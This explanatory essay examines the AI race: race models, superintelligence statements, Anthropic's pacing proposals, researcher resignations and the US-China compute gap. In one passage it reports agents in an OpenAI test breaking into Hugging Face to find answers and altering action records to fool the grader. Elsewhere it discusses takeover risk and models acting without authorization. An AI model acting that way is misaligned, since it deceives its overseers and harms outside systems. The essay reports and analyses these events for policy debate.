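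The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct for the 338 participants they analyzed. The strongest predictor was the other player's previous choice. An unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round.

The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. Being behind was only just a statistically significant predictor in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and was not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction. All of these results come from exploratory analysis after the original predictions failed. The experiment is decent evidence that people copy each other's recklessness, but the setback affected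 only the player who had taken the risk. An AI disaster would also affect rivals and bystanders, and the experiment can't show how people act when the risk is shared that widely.

### If nobody can control the system

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known version of the second argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand the result well enough to choose what it will want, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody intended. It would pursue those goals using resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it. Developers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would be left to try again. The book concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

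On this view, it makes no difference whether a careful American company or a careless Chinese one builds the first superintelligence, so the fear that a worse developer will get there first is no reason to hurry.

Suppose we change the 2013 model so that even total precautions work only one time in ten, and the winner succeeds with probability 0.1*s*. The gain and the loss from cutting safety both shrink to a tenth of what they were, so two teams with μ = *e* = 1 still choose *s* = 0.5, but the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 95%.

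In the model, pessimism alone doesn't slow the teams down, because somebody always builds the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to add the possibility that nobody does. If a world without the AI is worth more than 0.1 to each team, neither would want to build it even with no competitor, and each would race only out of fear that the other would build it. Negotiators would then be in a much better position than if both teams really wanted to build it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related case that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

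This argument depends on whether careful work could make the system controllable. One critic, commenting under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, found it deeply implausible that developers would have only one shot and could learn nothing useful from systems slightly weaker than superintelligence. The critic also thought that Yudkowsky's side had too little evidence that AI systems' goals will diverge from the intended ones in new situations. If the critic is right, a careful developer can lower the risk, so it matters who leads the race.

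Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is less pessimistic but also worried about speed. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in September he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. He has also said that the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if nobody intervenes and the labs build as fast as they can. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens on Earth.

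These two figures may not cover the same period, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much a slowdown would help. But they show that someone can expect humanity to keep control and still think racing is a terrible idea. Christiano's position requires only that more time and precautions would improve the odds and that the odds at full speed are very bad, not that alignment is nearly impossible.

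Stuart Russell's argument relies on even fewer assumptions. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute (FLI) press release, quotes him as saying that developers themselves see a significant chance that the technology will cause human extinction. Russell concludes that they should have to take adequate safety measures first. This is the ordinary standard for dangerous products, and it applies about as well to a 5% risk as to a 95% risk.

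### War and concentrated power

A race could end badly even if alignment works and the first superintelligence does exactly what its owners want. If a lead in AI could bring lasting military dominance, a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack before the gap becomes permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a general danger of technologies that could shift power between states.

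The country in front might not even intend to dominate anyone, but Eric Drexler argues in his newsletter essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Within a single government, military planners, intelligence analysts and politicians also judge uncertainty differently, which makes miscalculation more likely.

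States can also race when their rival is not a serious competitor. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, hurried partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would not have supported the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. According to the studies that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, early research linked rapid arming to the outbreak of war, but later work found the link only for some kinds of arms race. A 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with a higher probability of conflict, but that races involving nuclear weapons or bitter rivals were not. A race between the United States and China could easily fall under those exceptions. However, the studies mostly concern countries accumulating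 existing weapons. A sudden advantage from a new technology might be more dangerous, though there are few past cases to test this against.

Even a race that ends peacefully could give very few people enormous power. A government with a loyal superintelligence would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers, who can currently refuse. Most of the leaders surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security shared this worry. It also extends well beyond the AI safety community: the organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as PauseAI and FLI. The declaration, also posted on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, objects to "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions" and demands a ban on the race to superintelligence.

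Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, thinks that the agents companies are racing to build would absorb power instead of granting it. Other people fear an AI-backed dictatorship, which would require a system that its owner can control. They can't both be right about the same system, but both views count against racing. Winning is worthless if the system is uncontrollable, and everyone else has good reason to fear the winner if it can be controlled.

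The fear of a dictatorship can also make the race worse. In the 2013 model, believing that a rival would use AI to rule the world means a high *e*, and a higher *e* makes every team take fewer precautions. Campaigners who describe in detail what the wrong winner could do give each side a reason to reach AGI first.

### What opponents of racing have signed

Three public statements are often treated as evidence of agreement about racing. They ask for quite different things.

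The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) made the most specific proposal. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key developers. If the labs didn't act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It described the pause as "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race" to larger and less predictable models, and said that other AI development could continue. The letter collected 31,810 signatures. The institute listed Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) named Elon Musk.

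Signers endorsed a pause by a small number of companies, and most had no training run of their own to stop. The labs did not pause. Musk, who had signed, launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, a few months later. Someone could support a joint pause and still compete without one, but his example shows that a signature is weak evidence of how the signer will act.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. In one sentence, it states that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

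Signing the statement commits a person to taking the risk very seriously, but the sentence doesn't mention racing, pausing or any other policy. A signer could still think that their own company should build AGI first because it will be more careful, so the statement is almost no evidence about racing. It is good evidence that concern about extinction had become respectable.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute reported almost 65,000 early signatures, and its website later listed 134,015. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the heads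 of the leading American AI companies did not. Other signatories included the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

There is some disagreement about what the statement calls for. Russell denied that the proposal was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said the organizers had deliberately left the definitions to later lawmakers. A commenter on Tegmark's LessWrong post argued that the statement didn't have to mean legislation, citing the moratorium that biologists adopted in 1975 on some recombinant DNA experiments. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 statement, liked the safety condition but objected to the public support condition because smallpox vaccines and seatbelt laws had also been unpopular.

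The prohibition also applies only to superintelligence, which the preamble describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. AGI can fall well short of that, so someone could sign the statement and still want their company or country to reach AGI first, as long as it stopped there. Many signers would probably reject that position, since they expect AGI to help build superintelligence soon afterward. But even the strongest of the three statements does not quite say that racing toward AGI is wrong.

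Campaigners have since become more direct. In the autumn of 2026, the Center for AI Safety was preparing to deliver Team Human's statement, *#TeamHuman*, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. It calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, far more than the center's own one-sentence statement called for in 2023.

The AI companies' leaders have also changed their position, at least in their public statements. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Amodei's company of racing to build AI that can improve itself.

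## The case for staying at the frontier

Many people at the leading AI companies accept most of the case against racing. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern increases with seniority. Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

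Commercial pressure explains why companies stay at the frontier but does not justify it. There is a serious argument for staying based on the fear of worse competitors, and it has persuaded many people who think a catastrophe is quite likely.

### Why a worried company might build AI

The argument starts from the claim that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. If a worried company closes, its customers and researchers can move to its rivals. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers.

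The next claim is that the danger depends on who builds AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that AI carries fixed odds of disaster.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because the risk could depend heavily on developers' choices and still be unacceptable for even the most careful developer.

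Supporters think a careful company at the frontier can do things that it could not do from outside. It can show that caution is compatible with commercial success, so that companies start to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". It can study the strongest models, where the most worrying behavior appears first. It can also decide what its own models are like. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that after years of research on the stakes of powerful AI, he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude.

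Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that company safety teams are probably the biggest technical influence on whether AI systems are safe. He said Gemini is a single product that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, such as speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah's team has plenty of ideas and needs people who can get them into the product. Outsiders can still supply ideas, and he named Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted models as the most useful external research, but somebody inside the company has to put it into practice.

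Shah also thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default outcome, which makes his job easier to defend than if he expected disaster.

None of this shows that joining helps overall, because a new competitor also gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company leads and 40% if a careless one does. A careful company that enters the market has a 25% chance of taking a lead that would otherwise go to a careless rival. Its entry then reduces the risk by 0.25 × 20 = 5 percentage points. If the extra competition adds more than five points whoever leads, the company should have stayed out. More generally, joining reduces the risk only if

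*q*(*r* − *c*) > *d*,

where *q* is the chance that joining puts the careful company in the lead, *r* and *c* are the risks under a careless and a careful leader, and *d* is the risk added by the extra competition.

Nobody knows these numbers, but *d* could be large. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = *e* = 1 and no information about capabilities, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. All the teams in that model have the same motives, so it leaves out the benefit of an unusually careful team.

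### A lead over China

Supporters make a similar argument about countries. Anthropic set out its version in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026). The company shares the worry that AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation, and it considers a Chinese Communist Party that leads in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome.

In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and China has nothing comparable to the newest American systems until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and its cheap data centers spread through poorer countries.

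Anthropic thinks computing power will largely determine which of these futures happens. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have kept up partly by smuggling chips, using data centers abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wants the American government to block all three.

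The company's best answer to the charge of racing is that a country can widen its lead by slowing its rival down as well as by speeding up. Controls on chip exports slow the rival, so someone can support them without wanting any American company to hurry.

Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead is safer than a narrow one. If Chinese models were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip precautions, and governments would be reluctant to regulate. Chinese developers also seem to take fewer precautions at present. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

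But in Anthropic's preferred scenario, nobody seems to use the lead to be more cautious. The lead is still growing in 2028, whereas it would shrink if the leading country slowed down. A few American companies also share the frontier, so each still has rivals close behind. Amodei later wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about long enough for that work, if the American companies all agreed to use it that way.

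Anthropic objects to calling the competition a race because the word implies a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas it expects the contest to continue. That may well be right, but companies can also cut corners in a contest with no finish line. Anthropic still uses the word at times, describing the competition as "in large part a race for compute".

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety and believes they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It expects a large lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage. But Beijing might react differently, because a government has little reason to accept safety proposals it regards as a way of keeping it behind. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, China's Global Times called it an attempt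 to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony.

The ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider contrary evidence. That seems too strong, since Anthropic does respond to the objections that export controls speed up China's own chip industry and push its researchers to innovate. Anthropic's assumption that a country facing permanent inferiority would become more cooperative is much weaker.

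### From building carefully to slowing down

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought building carefully was enough. He called on the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly, and gave two reasons.

One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the agents in the test communicated through a shared software repository and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where they expected to find some of the test's answers. They then altered the records of their actions to try to fool the automated grader. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm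 of agents with similar motives could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so using them to study alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models would give researchers something useful to do with the extra time.

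This is a reasonable argument, although the timing suits Anthropic. As the political communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out, the company was already winning the race when it asked for a slower one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. According to the American Conservative article, the rules would burden new companies and create a cartel. Both objections are good reasons to want someone other than Anthropic to design the slowdown, but they don't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

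Amodei's plan has three steps:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's and check the company's safety practices | Each company; Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support |
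| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and countries such as China |

The embedded evaluators are the only measure that binds Anthropic without anyone else's agreement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls the measure serious but notes that it lets other people watch the company and doesn't slow it down. Amodei thinks the American government would have to grant an exemption from antitrust law for rivals to discuss limits on their pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

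OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit independent evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. But on August 28 OpenAI had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

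In November, Amodei followed up with principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training. A delay is better evidence of restraint than an essay because the company can lose some of its lead by delaying.

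### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, almost a year before Amodei called for a slowdown, Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided the community into two camps, "Race to superintelligence safely" and "Don't race to superintelligence". People in the first camp typically blame capitalism, weak regulation or China for making superintelligence inevitable, while people in the second expect it to bring extinction, tyranny or the loss of human control.

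Tegmark wanted his 2025 statement on superintelligence to separate the groups, and says he personally invited the company heads who didn't sign it. But he warned against sorting people by employer. Someone at a top company had told him he would sign if he weren't afraid it would hurt his career. Tegmark offered to collect pledges from employees to sign once a certain number of their colleagues had.

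He also thought that people who want to race safely tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while their opponents want binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei doesn't fit this pattern. He recommended regulation and a testing regime to the Senate as early as 2023, and in 2026 he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down.

An OpenAI employee replied that they would not sign the statement because they disagreed with it. They found it vague because superintelligence has no agreed definition and nobody has a way to separate work on it from other AI development. They also feared that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which they considered terrible for safety. They encouraged colleagues who disagreed with them to sign and did not expect OpenAI to punish anyone for signing. Another commenter guessed that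 employees were worried about how the company might treat them.

Secrecy is a real danger under any ban that nobody can verify. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. This supports the objection, but the objection seems to be more an argument for verification than an argument against a ban. Evaluators inside the companies would make secret projects harder to run with or without a ban, though they would be little help against a government that refused to admit them.

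Other commenters disliked the division. One, identified in a later reply as Raemon, thought it captured a real difference but worried that naming two sides would make the split worse. Raemon also pointed out that the division groups people who never want superintelligence with people who would accept it once developers can build it safely. In several replies, commenters said that both groups want to stop the race for now.

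A commenter who leaned toward building AI objected to Yudkowsky's proposed treaty on political grounds. They thought it was far broader than any existing agreement and that he had left the details to the reader. They would have taken him more seriously if he had proposed something like the New START treaty on nuclear weapons. This is a strong practical objection to relying on a ban, but it doesn't show that building AI is safe.

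In the sharpest exchange, one commenter proposed a third group of people, so uncertain about both alignment and stopping the race that they want to fund both. Another replied that this group "is fake", claiming that most people who say they do alignment research while opposing the race actually support racing. This commenter guessed that almost nobody deserves funding as a sincere member of the group. A third objected that a position can be confused or unusual and still be sincere, and doubted that most people who held this one were dishonest.

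Neither side offered much evidence. One commenter in the thread used to want to build AI before someone evil did, but gave up that view after realizing how hard alignment is. The commenter now thinks about how to make the racers' systems safe, because they expect efforts to stop the race to fail, but still supports those efforts. That sounds like a sincere version of the middle position, although one example can't show how common it is.

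### People who left and people who stayed

Resigning from a company is a greater sacrifice than commenting on a forum. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would vest. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

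Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarizes his interview with the Wall Street Journal, adds that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

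Coxon is an awkward critic for Anthropic because he accepts much of what the company claims about itself but still rejects its strategy. His resignation post, much of which appears in Financial Express's *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, describes staff who believe nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He thought rushing alignment would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path.

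He thought better paths might exist. In the fuller text of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, which might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. He also asked researchers whether they should quietly carry on because AI is "happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

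That question exposes a weakness in the case for participation. Staff at each company can cite the other companies as proof that AI will arrive regardless. Perhaps no single company could stop the race by leaving, but together the companies could stop much of it.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic replied publicly, and neither disputed the danger. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them toward better behavior. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with Coxon that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He later clarified that he thought present models posed little risk and that he was worried about what recursive self-improvement would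 produce.

These replies make it hard to argue that people stay only because they underestimate the risk. Both men presumably have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but publicly agreeing with a departing critic is unlikely to serve it.

Researchers can leave AI companies and still influence them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before the aftermath of Coxon's announcement prompted him to explain why. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He was going to METR, one of the organizations that Amodei wants inside the companies. If outside evaluators get the access Amodei promised, safety researchers will have less need to work for a company to study its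 strongest models, though they will still depend on companies to let them in.

In October, Yoshua Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He concedes there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

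Bengio rejects both the argument that America must reach AGI before China and each company's belief that only it will behave morally. At most one of the companies can be right, but some may still be more careful than others, and the case for participation requires only that difference. Bengio replies that none of the companies, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, the difference between a careful leader and a careless one may be too small to justify another competitor.

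Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero gives safety researchers somewhere else to work, but its success would not by itself stop the companies they left.

### Where the two sides agree

Amodei and Coxon both think that competition makes AI more dangerous, that self-improving systems could escape human control, and that companies should coordinate to slow down. They disagree about what a company should do before anyone else agrees to stop. Amodei wants Anthropic to remain at the frontier and to slow down mainly in step with others, while Coxon was no longer willing to help it get there.

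Amodei and Bengio also attach different conditions to a slowdown. Amodei wants to preserve the democratic lead over China, while Bengio rejects the claim that the United States must win. People on both sides can agree that racing toward AGI is dangerous. But those who stay at the frontier don't accept that their participation makes the danger worse, and those urging them to leave think it often does.

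## Can a race be stopped, and does a lead buy safety

In November 2026, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether he is right depends partly on how close Chinese developers are, what leading companies do with a lead, and whether countries could check on each other. Someone who disagreed with him about those facts could share all his fears about the race and still want Anthropic to stop.

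### Is a rival close enough to force the pace?

Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, examines this claim in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

The lead looks enormous when measured in chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a unit. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade.

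China has plenty of electricity, but its chips do less computing per watt. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do 40% as much computing. Huawei is also short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing per gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match Nvidia's total but still produce only a ninth of Nvidia's computing power.

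The lead looks much smaller if one compares models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) puts it at 2.7% in March on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. But an American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

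China has a sixteenth of America's computing power but is only half a year behind. Heffernan reports that the institute attributes this to distillation, which is training on the outputs of another developer's models. By the institute's account, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and Chinese developers recover roughly half of that by distilling American models.

If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount to the lead, each of the four doublings in a factor of 16 adds about three months. A fifth doubling would add about three more, but the trailing side would recover about half of that through distillation. Stopping distillation would add more than six months. These figures are rough, but they suggest that export controls on chips are a slow way to extend the lead.

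The size of a country's lead also limits how much time it can gain by slowing down alone. If American companies would build some dangerous system 6.5 months before Chinese companies, they could delay it by at most 6.5 months without losing first place. That is about half of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for, since he wants an extra year or two for alignment work.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If half of China's catching up comes from distillation, slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. Similarly, Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it, so he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

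Qian thinks no lead will ever feel large enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. Qian also argues that many of the reasons people give for fearing China are weak. One is that scientists are returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

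This is a good objection to using the lead as a reason to delay regulation indefinitely. Supporters could answer it by saying in advance how large a lead would be enough for them to slow down.

American companies also have closer rivals at home. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Domestic rivals probably affect the month-to-month pace more than China does, but one government could slow them all at once.

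A successful crackdown on distillation would help show how independent the Chinese developers are. If their lag then grew toward 13 months, they would turn out to be followers who can't easily overtake, and an American slowdown would be safer than Amodei fears. If the lag stayed at six months, he would have a stronger case for caution about slowing down alone.

### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

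A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down or to do safety work it would otherwise skip. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows that the company makes such sacrifices. Critics expect commercial pressure to use up any lead a company gets.

The most detailed outside assessment of a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

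METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still led the work and used the models mainly as assistants. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine it closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. His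 worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in the middle of METR's review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. This is consistent with his proposal that companies slow down together, but it is also evidence that a worried leader keeps going by default.

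Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

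On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The announcement did not lead to a general halt. Twenty days later, Amodei described several restrictions, which he presented as voluntary first steps toward the laws he wanted.

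The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* details those restrictions, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier case involving the model Mythos.

| What Anthropic did | For how long | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Held back Mythos | February to June 2026 | Release |
| Delayed pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Training |
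| Barred each new frontier model from capabilities research | 14 days after training | AI-assisted research |
| Paused general release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Release |

Holding back a release can prevent misuse, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race, because a company can still use the model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, replying to Amodei's September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

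The pretraining delay is therefore the best documented case of a leading developer giving up some of its lead. The delay was six weeks, about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead over China and a larger share of a lead over an American rival. Amodei said the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He also said no safety incident had prompted it.

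Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's securities filing of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the delay wasn't a response to the November 10 announcement either. The article's author complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can verify the new one, but still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile the company kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9.

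The 14-day rule is weaker. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls it badly inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it needs six more generations to reach a critical level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations, roughly the extra time he has asked for.

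Even those totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait and lose only the advantage of the new one. Anthropic also exempts safety work from its rule and decides what counts as safety work.

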